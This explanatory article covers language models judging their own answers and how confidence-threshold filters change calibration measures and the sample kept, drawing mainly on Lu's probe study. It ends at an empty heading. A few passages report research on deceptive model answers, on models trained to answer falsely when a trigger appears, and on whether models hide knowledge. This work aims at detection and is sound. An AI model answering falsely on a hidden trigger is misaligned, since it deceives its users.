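# Discarding uncertain self-judgements: how confidence thresholds change measured calibration and the sample

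## What is a self-judgement, and what does a confidence filter remove?

A self-judgement is a language model's verdict that its own answer is correct or incorrect. Researchers ask the model a question, record its answer, and then ask it whether that answer is right. The verdict usually comes with a judgement probability, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to its answer being correct. Comparing these probabilities with an answer key shows how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

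Some researchers choose a confidence threshold, keep the judgements that a model makes with high confidence in either direction, and drop the uncertain ones in between. Every statistic they then compute describes only the remaining answers, and it can differ greatly from the same statistic for the full set. In an invented set of 100 answers, such a filter nearly doubles a standard measure of how closely verdicts are associated with correctness, without changing any rating or answer.

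### Asking a model about its own answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one to print. Anyone with access to those probabilities can compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of relying on the printed word.

The method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer as a "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They called the probability the model gave to the True option P(True). They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True)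 was mostly close to 50% and poorly matched how often the answers were correct. Adding a few examples improved it. But when Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used nearly the same procedure on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, almost all the ratings were close to 0% or 100%. A filter that drops ratings near the middle would therefore remove a great deal of the 2022 data collected without examples, but very little of the Qwen data.

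A recent version of the question comes from Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*: "Do you believe the answer above is correct? Answer only with Yes or No." The judgement probability is then

judgement probability = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the model puts 0.60 on "Yes", 0.15 on "No" and the remaining 0.25 on other tokens. The judgement probability excludes the other tokens, so it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This is the probability of "Yes" given that the model says either "Yes" or "No".

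The formula leaves some practical choices open. The same word can exist as several tokens, with or without a leading space or in capitals. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants of "True" and "False" before dividing. One or both words may also be missing from the software's list of probabilities. Lu's procedure keeps at most four candidate tokens. If only "Yes" is among them, Lu uses its probability; if only "No" is, Lu uses one minus its probability; if neither is, Lu sets the judgement probability to 0.5. This default marks a missing reading, but it has the same value as an undecided verdict, so a filter that discards uncertain judgements will discard it too.

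A self-judgement can also be recorded as the printed word alone, without its probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes this bare verdict as a one-bit degradation of the underlying score. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and a model that gives it 0.95 can both print "Yes", so a confidence filter can't be applied to the verdict alone.

Many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities that the formula needs. In *Operadic consistency* (2026), the calculation was possible for nine of twelve models. For the other three, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interface returned a probability for the top token only. The alternative is to ask the model to write its confidence as a number. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), early work fine-tuned GPT-3 to write percentages such as "61%", and later studies that only prompted models for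 a number found that the models were overconfident. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right.

The confidence scores that models write tend to be coarse. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model write a score alongside each of 10,705 answers, and it used only eight distinct values. Raising the threshold on such scores has no effect until it passes one of those values, and then the filter discards every answer with that score.

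### What "confidence" refers to

In this literature, "confidence" refers to at least three quantities, and filtering on one does not filter on the others.

Confidence can mean belief that the answer is correct, which is the judgement probability p. It can also mean certainty about the verdict, whether the verdict is that the answer is right or wrong, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.5 or higher and differ below that. Certainty is lowest at 0.5 and rises again as p falls towards 0, so a rating of 0.05 means almost no belief in the answer but a certainty of 0.95 that it is wrong.

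Verbal labels show more clearly than numbers that a low probability can be a confident judgement. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). "No chance" is as emphatic as "Almost certain", so a filter that required a certainty of 0.7 would keep both. It would drop "Unlikely" (0.3–0.4), "Likely" (0.6–0.7) and the two classes between them.

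There is some evidence that low ratings can be real verdicts. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a set of two-option dilemmas, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an instruction to state a falsehood. The model's reported belief in its own answer was 0.813 lower with the second instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The low ratings persisted when models saw their answers again in a fresh context without the instruction, which is evidence that the models were not merely echoing it.

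Finally, "confidence" can mean the probability that the model generates the particular tokens in its answer. The judgement probability is also a token probability, but it is the probability of the word "Yes" in reply to a question about correctness. A correct answer can have improbable wording. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right and share the probability between them. Matta and colleagues make the same distinction formally. Randomness in which answer a model samples comes from the decoding procedure, and treating it as uncertainty about the world requires an extra assumption.

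The probability of an answer's wording can change while its correctness stays the same. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four question sets, held each answer and its grade fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence also seems to reflect more than the probability of the wording. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variance in its stated confidence after accounting for the answer's token probabilities.

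The judgement probability itself depends on the wording of the prompt. Phalod tested two wordings of the verification question with one small Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Right answers outscored wrong ones at a rate of 0.548 with one wording and 0.620 with the other, where 0.5 is chance. The probability is best treated as the model's response to a particular question.

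### Symmetric and one-sided filters

A symmetric filter has one threshold, τ (tau), of at least 0.5. It keeps a judgement if p is at least τ or at most 1 − τ, which is the same as requiring a certainty of at least τ. It discards the middle band, the judgement probabilities strictly between 1 − τ and τ. At τ = 0.7, the main setting in Lu's 2026 study, the filter keeps ratings of 0.7 and above and ratings of 0.3 and below. At τ = 0.5 the band is empty and the filter removes nothing, but a rating of exactly 0.5 meets both conditions, so the researcher needs a rule for which side to put it on. The keep rate is the share of judged answers that the filter keeps. Answers on the upper side count as endorsed, meaning that the model judges them correct, and answers on the lower side count as rejected.

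A one-sided filter keeps only one end of the scale, and is the more common kind where software has to act on the answers. In the usual arrangement, described by Alves and Vermeersch, the system acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Answers at 0.05 and 0.5 both go to the reviewer, which is sensible because nobody should act on either without a check. In an early use of a one-sided filter, Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than answers overall. But a filter that keeps only the answers a model endorses cannot show whether its rejections are informative, because that requires both ends of the scale.

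### Four cells, a curve and a ratio

Each judged answer falls into one of four cells, depending on the model's verdict and the answer key. Cell A holds correct answers that the model endorses, B correct answers that it rejects, C wrong answers that it endorses, and D wrong answers that it rejects. B and C are the conflict cells, where the verdict and the key disagree. Statisticians call this a 2 × 2 table, which Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, describes as the cross-classification of two yes/no variables, with counts in the cells. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the same four outcomes in its evaluation and summarises them by the share of verdicts that match the key, (A + D) divided by the total.

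In an invented example, the model rates 100 of its answers. It rates 40 at 0.9, and 32 of those are correct. It rates 30 at 0.55, of which 16 are correct, and 30 at 0.1, of which 9 are correct. Altogether, 57 of the 100 are correct.

Calibration is how closely the ratings match these frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence, 80 should be correct. The calibration curve plots the share of correct answers at each level of judgement probability, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The invented model's curve has three points. At 0.9 the share correct is 0.80, at 0.55 it is 0.53, and at 0.1 it is 0.30. So the model's ratings are somewhat too high for its top-rated answers, about right in the middle, and much too low for the answers it rejects.

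Calibration error reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between judgement probability and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

calibration error = (40 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.017 + 30 × 0.20) / 100 ≈ 0.105

Real ratings take many values, so researchers group them into bins before measuring calibration. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Two papers can therefore report different calibration errors for identical data.

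A low calibration error does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the invented model had rated all 100 answers at 0.57, its calibration error would be exactly zero, but its ratings would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A symmetric filter at 0.7 would also discard the entire sample. Matta and colleagues use a constant rating of this kind to argue that calibration is not enough. They add that calibration is always a property of a set of ratings together with a particular set of answers, so the same ratings may not be calibrated for different answers.

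The odds ratio measures the association between endorsement and correctness, which calibration error leaves out. The odds of being correct are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Without a filter, the model endorses 70 answers, 48 correct and 22 wrong, for odds of 2.18. It rejects 30, 9 correct and 21 wrong, for odds of 0.43. The odds ratio is 2.18 / 0.43, or 5.1, so the odds of being correct are about five times as high for an endorsed answer as for a rejected one. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that endorsement and correctness are unrelated. The ratio can also be calculated directly as (A × D) / (B × C), here (48 × 21) / (9 × 22). *Key Measures in Epidemiology* notes that the ratio is the same whichever variable one starts from, so comparing the odds of endorsement for correct answers (48 to 9) with those for wrong answers (22 to 21) also gives 5.1.

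Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the 30 answers at 0.55 and nothing else.

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct, endorsed | 48 | 32 |
| B: correct, rejected | 9 | 9 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | 22 | 8 |
| D: wrong, rejected | 21 | 21 |
| Answers kept | 100 | 70 |
| Verdicts that match the key | 69% | 76% |
| Odds ratio | 5.1 | 9.3 |

All 30 removed answers had counted as endorsed, so A and C shrink while B and D stay the same. The removed answers were correct only slightly more than half the time, so the odds of being correct among endorsed answers rise from 2.18 to 4.0, and the odds ratio rises to 9.3. Accuracy hardly changes, from 57% in the full sample to 59% in the filtered one. A one-sided filter at 0.7 would have kept only the 40 answers at 0.9. Their accuracy is 80%, but the odds ratio would be undefined because B and D would be empty. Both odds ratios in the table are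 correct for the answers they describe, 5.1 for all 100 and 9.3 for the 70 on which the model's certainty reached 0.7.

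## Why do researchers discard uncertain judgements?

Researchers usually apply a symmetric filter because they want to compare the answers a model believes with those it disbelieves. To do this, they have to convert each judgement probability into a yes-or-no label. The simplest way is to cut the scale at 0.5, but this gives ratings of 0.49 and 0.51 opposite labels, and 0.51 and 0.99 the same one, even though a rating near 0.5 is poor evidence for either label.

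Dropping the middle band leaves two groups that clearly differ in the model's ratings. That should make other differences between them easier to see, especially when the comparison uses averages. If many endorsed answers are rated just above 0.5 and many rejected answers just below it, the two groups' averages move closer together.

Lu uses confidence only to exclude weak judgements. One of the study's checks suggests that strong judgements are fairly stable. Lu asked the models about a set of multiple-choice answers again, replacing Yes and No with the letters X and Y. In one version X meant "correct", and in the other Y did. Where both versions produced a confident verdict, the verdicts agreed for 92.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and question set. But Lu gives no matching figure for uncertain judgements, so the check doesn't show that the filter removes the less stable ones.

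The filter also removes the missing readings that Lu's procedure records as 0.5, but this hardly mattered here. When Lu compared the procedure with one that used the full Yes and No scores, the largest change in any judgement probability was about one millionth.

### Why Lu needed confident conflicts

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can often use a tool called a probe to predict from these activations whether an answer is correct. One simple probe is a direction, which researchers calculate by subtracting the average activations of wrong answers from the average activations of correct ones. They then score new answers by how far their activations lie along that direction. Some directions also work on types of question that researchers didn't use to fit them, which could mean that models have a reusable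 internal representation of truth.

Lu points out that a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may be tracking the model's judgement of its answers rather than their correctness, since the judgement usually agrees with the answer key. Only the conflict cells, B (correct but rejected) and C (wrong but endorsed), can distinguish these explanations, because the judgement and the key agree in cells A and D. A direction that tracks correctness should score B above C, while one that tracks self-judgement should score C above B.

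Suppose an invented probe scores each answer by adding plus or minus 1 for correctness and plus or minus 2 for endorsement. It gives a higher score to wrong answers that the model endorses (cell C, which scores 1) than to right answers that it doesn't (cell B, which scores −1). But if we compare only cell A, which scores 3, with cell D, which scores −3, the probe seems to separate right from wrong very well.

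The filter matters because this test needs clear conflicts between whether an answer is correct and how the model rates it. A wrong answer rated 0.52 technically belongs to cell C, but the rating is barely an endorsement, so the answer is weak evidence about which signal the probe tracks.

### How Lu built the sample

Lu tested four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The mathematics questions came from a pool of 16,700 problems. A smaller Qwen model tried each problem eight times, and Lu removed those it solved every time, along with roughly the 10% that produced the longest responses, leaving 5,549. The film set had 17,856 records, each with a question about which actor played a given character in a given film.

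Each model then answered every question eight times, with random sampling so that its answers could vary. Lu kept the questions for which a model had produced at least one correct and one wrong usable answer, and drew one of each at random. The same model judged both answers with the Yes/No question. Lu kept the pair only if both judgements passed the filter at τ = 0.7.

In Lu's illustration, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives a judgement probability of 0.86. The answer goes in cell C because it is wrong and the model judged it correct with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

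Depending on the model and subject, 362 to 2,780 pairs remained, containing 249 to 2,146 conflict answers. Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, so the correct answers don't come from easier questions than the wrong ones.

### How Lu fitted and tested the directions

Lu recorded the activations at the final token of each answer, before the model saw the judgement question. For each layer, Lu averaged the activations in each of the four cells. Writing these averages as μA, μB, μC and μD, the two directions are

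self-judgement direction = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

correctness direction = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

The first direction compares endorsed with rejected answers, separately among correct and wrong answers. The second compares correct with wrong answers, separately among endorsed and rejected answers. Every cell has the same weight, however many answers it holds. Adding the two directions gives μA − μD, the contrast between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones, which therefore mixes correctness with endorsement.

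Next, Lu fitted both directions on one subject and used them, unchanged, to score the conflict answers in the other. Lu measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from another, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is more often wrong than right.

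The AUC for the self-judgement direction is the probability that a C answer scores higher than a B answer, and the AUC for the correctness direction is the probability that a B answer scores higher than a C answer. Lu averaged each AUC over the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model, then subtracted the correctness AUC from the self-judgement AUC. A positive difference means that the self-judgement direction ranked C answers above B answers more reliably than the correctness direction ranked B answers above C answers.

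| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement AUC | Correctness AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.601 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.422 |
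| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.566 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.761 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.334 |

The self-judgement direction kept its meaning in all eight tests, with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction's AUCs ranged from 0.167 to 0.441, so it did not keep its meaning. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC was entirely below 0.5 in every test except OLMo's, where the AUC of 0.441 is compatible with chance.

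An AUC well below 0.5 indicates a reversed ranking, not just a lost signal. B and C are the only groups in the test, so a correctness AUC of 0.167 means that the direction ranked C above B with probability 0.833 (calculated from Lu's figure). The supposed correctness direction mostly tracked the model's judgement.

A large difference between the AUCs does not show that Lu isolated two separate signals. If the two directions were identical and ranked C above B with probability 0.75, the AUCs would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference would be 0.50. A further analysis using all four cells also gives reason to doubt that the signals are separate, because both directions responded more strongly to self-judgement than to correctness after transfer.

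The result matters for ordinary probes because Lu also found it without using judgement labels. Lu fitted a direction by subtracting the average for all wrong answers from the average for all correct ones. That direction ranked C above B in all eight tests, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

Even when Lu fitted and tested the directions on different questions from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance only for Llama on mathematics. Its AUC there was 0.693, compared with 0.652 for self-judgement, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. In the other seven cases, the correctness direction's AUC ranged from 0.219 to 0.483. Llama's result shows that activations can carry a usable correctness signal on conflict answers, at least for one model and subject.

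Lu also tested the directions on MMLU, a multiple-choice set covering academic subjects, and on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. All 16 self-judgement AUCs were above 0.5 and all 16 correctness AUCs were below it, although some confidence intervals included 0.5. In the main tests, the gap between the directions remained after Lu adjusted for answer length and the probability of the answer's wording.

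Lu states that the sample does not estimate how common conflicts are in ordinary use. It excludes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, and pairs with an uncertain judgement. The pairing also makes exactly half the answers correct. The main finding doesn't seem to depend on the filter, since the pattern also appeared, though somewhat weaker, at τ = 0.5, where the filter discards nothing.

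### Are extreme ratings more reliable?

Psychologists have argued about a similar practice for decades. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) examines studies that select people with very high or very low scores on one measure and ignore everyone in between. An early example is Alfred Binet's 1900 study, which compared the 5 children judged most intelligent in a class of 32 with the 6 judged least intelligent.

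Testing only people with extreme scores on the first measurement is useful when the second is expensive, because it gives a better chance of detecting a relationship with the same number of people. A long-standing rule of thumb is to take about 27% of the population from each end. If both measurements already exist for everyone, though, deleting the middle usually makes a real relationship harder to detect.

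Most calibration studies are in that second position, because the researcher already has the judgement and the answer key before applying the filter. Lu's study is a partial exception, because Lu first extracted activations only for answers that passed the filter and later had to add the missing ones to test other thresholds. Leaving them out at first probably saved little work compared with the work of generating eight answers to every question.

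Researchers also commonly defend using extreme groups by saying that scores in the middle are less reliable. Preacher and colleagues argue that the opposite is usually true of psychological scales. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In their example, a 15-item questionnaire has a reliability of 0.42 in the middle half of the population and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Combining the two outer quarters raises the figure to 0.88, above the 0.81 for the whole population. This happens because the combined group has more real variation but the same measurement error, so no individual score becomes more accurate.

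Extreme scores also tend to move back towards the middle when researchers repeat a measurement. Preacher and colleagues simulated two measurements of 1,000 people, correlated at 0.90, and took the top and bottom thirds as the extreme groups. Only about 81% of the people in an extreme group the first time were in one the second time.

One reply to this objection is that the reliability figures depend on how the questionnaire was built. Most of its items distinguish best between people near the average, so it measures those people best. A judgement probability comes from one question and two token scores, and there is no general reason to expect its errors to follow the same pattern.

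The second reply is that a filter for yes-or-no labels only needs ratings to stay on the same side of the scale. A rating that falls from 0.95 to 0.75 is still an endorsement. In the same simulation, 5 of the 666 people in the extreme groups moved to the opposite extreme, which is under 1% (calculated from the simulation's counts). When the correlation was 0.80, 25 people did, or just under 4%. These replies make the filter reasonable for choosing labels, but they don't show that a model's confident ratings are its most accurate ones.

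*Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) lists what researchers assume when they sort extreme scores into "low" and "high". They assume that two underlying categories exist, that each case is in the right one, that the categories are equally common, and that membership is stable. The assumption of equal size matters less for a fixed threshold such as 0.7, which can leave groups of any size. The assumption that two categories exist is harder to defend, because a model may hold beliefs of every strength. A yes-or-no label also treats scores of 0.71 and 0.99 as the same, even after uncertain judgements are discarded.

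Preacher and colleagues accept that extreme groups can show whether a relationship exists and its direction. They object to using such groups to measure its strength, because removing the middle usually inflates standardised measures such as correlations. This objection does not undermine Lu's central claim, which is about which of two opposite rankings the activations follow. The exact AUCs are less likely to apply to other samples, because they describe confident conflicts in a selected sample.

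### What the middle band can explain

Uncertain answers sometimes contain the explanation a researcher is looking for. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied why probes often identified true statements better than a model's own output did. Some researchers had taken this gap as a sign that models "lie", meaning that they represent the truth internally but output something else.

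Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three question sets. They compared a probe with a "query", meaning the probability the model gave to an answer when asked directly. The probe was always more accurate, but its lead varied widely. For GPT-J, the lead was 0.7 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions drawn from web searches (62.5% against 61.8%) and 20.6 points on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%).

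They then divided both probabilities into thirds, which gave nine categories. If models were hiding knowledge, many answers should have fallen in the category where the probe was confidently right and the query confidently wrong. Only CREAK had a significant number of these, and it also had many probe errors. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the query was uncertain. In many cases the probe did better because it was better calibrated on uncertain answers, and it did not have a larger share of confident, correct answers.

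A symmetric filter on both probabilities would have removed most of these disagreements, and the remaining confident ones could have made hidden knowledge seem a much more common cause than it was. The grid avoided this by treating uncertainty as a separate category, even though its boundaries of one third and two thirds are close to Lu's 0.3 and 0.7.

The study is a limited guide to newer models. It used one prompt template per experiment, and the probe was trained on many labelled examples while the model answered without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs, its direct answers beat the original model's probe on two of the three sets. Lu also studies a different question, how a model's judgement conflicts with the answer key, and confident cases are the right ones to examine for that purpose. But confident and uncertain conflicts may have different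 causes, and a filtered sample can only reveal the confident ones.

### Studies that keep belief graded

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by keeping belief on a scale. Asad and colleagues asked models to rate their belief in an answer using ten ordered categories, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. They also asked how firmly the models could defend the answer if challenged, which they call commitment. Their main measure is commitment minus belief.

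The comparisons used answers that two models, Qwen and GLM, gave without any instruction to state a falsehood. The average gap was positive in all eight comparisons (0.03 to 0.31) for answers that a separate monitoring model classed as deceptive, and negative in all eight (−0.17 to −0.001) for the others. Yes-or-no labels would have hidden many of these differences, since an answer with a belief of 0.6 and a commitment of 0.9 would count as "yes" on both.

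Asad and colleagues also tested whether low belief ratings could identify deceptive answers. Qwen's ratings did so with AUCs of 0.884 on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting pressures, and 0.864 on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. An AUC uses the order of all the ratings, so calculating it doesn't require setting a threshold or discarding the ratings in the middle.

In one experiment, Asad and colleagues excluded data based on how models behaved rather than how strong their beliefs were. The experiment used models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when a harmless trigger, such as a morning timestamp, appeared in the prompt. To qualify, a combination of model and trigger needed at least 90% accuracy without the trigger, at most 60% with it, and enough readable belief and commitment ratings. Asad and colleagues set these criteria before looking at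 the ratings, and 6 of the 12 combinations qualified.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, go further and treat belief as a hidden quantity between 0 and 1 that any single response measures imperfectly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one belief value from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

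These results weaken the argument that a rating near 0.5 supports neither label. Some of the prompts told the model to act whenever the probability exceeded a stated threshold. A belief of 0.5 is a clear reason to act if the threshold is 33%, and a clear reason not to if it is 67%. It is uninformative only if the question forces a choice at 0.5. Smolin and Wilder also suggest handling noisy judgements by asking about the same case in several ways and combining the responses. This requires many more queries, along with assumptions about how belief relates to each kind of response, but it doesn't require discarding any cases.

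Part of Lu's design could use graded belief. In one of the checks, Lu estimates the directions by regression, coding each judgement as +1 or −1. A researcher could instead code it as 2p − 1, where p is the judgement probability. A probability of 0.9 would then become 0.8, 0.55 would become 0.1 and 0.5 would become zero, so the researcher could keep uncertain answers in the sample without treating them as firm judgements. The final comparison of B with C would still need a yes-or-no label, because it depends on which side of the scale each answer falls.

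## Which judgements survive the filter?

The share of judgements that a symmetric filter keeps depends on where a model's ratings fall. A threshold of 0.8 removes very few judgements if nearly all the ratings are close to 0 or 1, but removes most of them if most ratings are near the middle. Lu tested models of both kinds, and the filtered samples differ greatly in size and make-up.

### Keep rates and the shape of the ratings

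To see how much the choice of threshold mattered, Lu went back to all the answers that the models had judged and applied four thresholds. For this check Lu used a row filter, which tests each answer alone, so one answer to a question could stay when the other went. At τ = 0.5 the filter keeps everything. The keep rates at the other thresholds were:

| Model and subject | Answers judged | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
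|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 3,532 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 5,210 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 5,406 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 2,202 | 96.4% | 91.1% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 7,364 | 94.0% | 86.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 6,788 | 85.6% | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 2,186 | 82.6% | 67.0% | 45.9% |
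| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 3,168 | 68.2% | 42.8% | 14.0% |

In mathematics at τ = 0.8, the filter keeps 92.4% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, about half of Llama's, and only 445 of OLMo's 3,168. Lu treats the OLMo sample as a stress test because it is so small.

The counts also give a rough picture of the ratings themselves. An answer that passes at 0.7 and fails at 0.8 must have a rating between 0.7 and 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.3, and its verdict shows which. Subtracting the counts at successive thresholds therefore gives the share of mathematics answers in each band (calculated from Lu's counts):

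| Judgement probability | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 25.0% | 74.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 21.1% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 8.3% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.8% | 7.7% |
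| 0.2 or less | 67.5% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 9.0% |

The two Qwen models have similar keep rates, but the smaller one rated three quarters of its answers at 0.8 or higher, while the larger one rated two thirds of its answers at 0.2 or lower. Each model was judging its own answers, and half of each model's answers were correct. A high keep rate therefore shows that a model's ratings are extreme, but not whether they are mostly high or mostly low.

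OLMo's ratings are distributed differently, with about 60% between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of its endorsements are therefore weak, and a threshold of 0.8 removes them.

Keep rates can also differ by subject within one model. At τ = 0.8, the filter keeps a much larger share of film answers than of mathematics answers for both Llama and OLMo. If a researcher pooled OLMo's two sets, filtering would reduce the share of mathematics answers from 59% to 31% (calculated from the same counts), leaving a sample of mostly film answers.

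### Missing readings that look like uncertainty

A rating can also fall in the middle band because the software failed to read the verdict. Lu's procedure records 0.5 when neither "Yes" nor "No" is among its four candidate tokens, so the filter discards these answers along with the undecided ones.

A partial reading can have the same effect. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.65 and "No" a probability of 0.01, and three other tokens push "No" out of the top four. The full formula would give 0.65 / 0.66, or about 0.98, a very confident endorsement. But when "No" is missing, the procedure uses the probability of "Yes" unchanged, so it would record 0.65, and a filter at 0.7 would discard the answer.

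Lu's audit compared the scoring rule with the full formula on every judged answer, including those the filter had removed, and found almost no difference. Using the full formula would not have moved any verdict across 0.5, or any pair into or out of the main sample at 0.7.

The audit also helps explain OLMo's low keep rate. If many of its mid-scale ratings had been defaults, the full formula would have moved at least some of them a long way. It moved none of them, so OLMo's ratings do lie near the middle. The audit covers only four models and one Yes/No question, however. Another model's most likely tokens might include "Correct", "Sure" or a line break, and the same defaults could then remove many confident verdicts.

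### How the filter changes the mix of answers

The mathematics and film sets started out exactly half correct, because Lu had drawn one correct and one wrong answer to each question. The filter doesn't use the answer key, but it removes more of one kind of answer than the other if a model's certainty differs between its correct and its wrong answers. The next table gives the share of the remaining answers that are correct and the share that the model endorses, calculated from Lu's counts.

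| Model and subject | Correct, τ = 0.7 | Correct, τ = 0.8 | Endorsed, τ = 0.5 | Endorsed, τ = 0.7 | Endorsed, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 49.5% | 49.3% | 19.8% | 18.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 49.5% | 49.4% | 29.0% | 27.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 52.1% | 53.4% | 81.4% | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 49.8% | 49.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 62.1% |
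| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 47.5% | 45.6% | 25.7% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 46.0% | 40.2% | 49.9% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 50.9% | 44.0% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 36.0% |

In Llama's mathematics sample, the filter at τ = 0.8 keeps 42% of the correct answers and 59% of the wrong ones, which lowers the correct share to 41.4%. This happens because Llama's confidence is highest on the wrong answers it rejects (cell D). The filter keeps 69% of those, compared with 38% of the correct answers that Llama endorses (cell A).

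Qwen2.5-7B shows the opposite pattern in mathematics. Its confidence is highest for the correct answers it endorses, and 96% of these pass the 0.8 threshold. Filtering raises the share of correct answers to 53.4%. Only 26% of the discarded answers are correct, compared with 59% for Llama. So a rating near the middle doesn't mean that an answer has an even chance of being right, and the discarded answers can be mostly correct or mostly incorrect.

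The largest reversal is in OLMo's mathematics verdicts. OLMo endorses 64.7% of its answers before filtering and 61.1% of those left at a confidence threshold of 0.7, but only 36.0% of those left at 0.8. From 0.7 to 0.8, the number of endorsed answers falls from 829 to 160, and the number of rejected answers from 528 to 285. Many of OLMo's ratings are just above 0.7, and raising the threshold to 0.8 removes all of them. Someone who saw only the sample at 0.8 would conclude that OLMo usually rejects its own mathematics answers, although it endorses nearly two thirds of them before filtering.

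OLMo's correct share in mathematics also shows that results at one threshold don't reliably predict results at the next. A threshold of 0.7 removes more than half the answers but barely changes the correct share, which is 50.9%. At 0.8, the correct share drops to 44.0%.

### Why the balance matters

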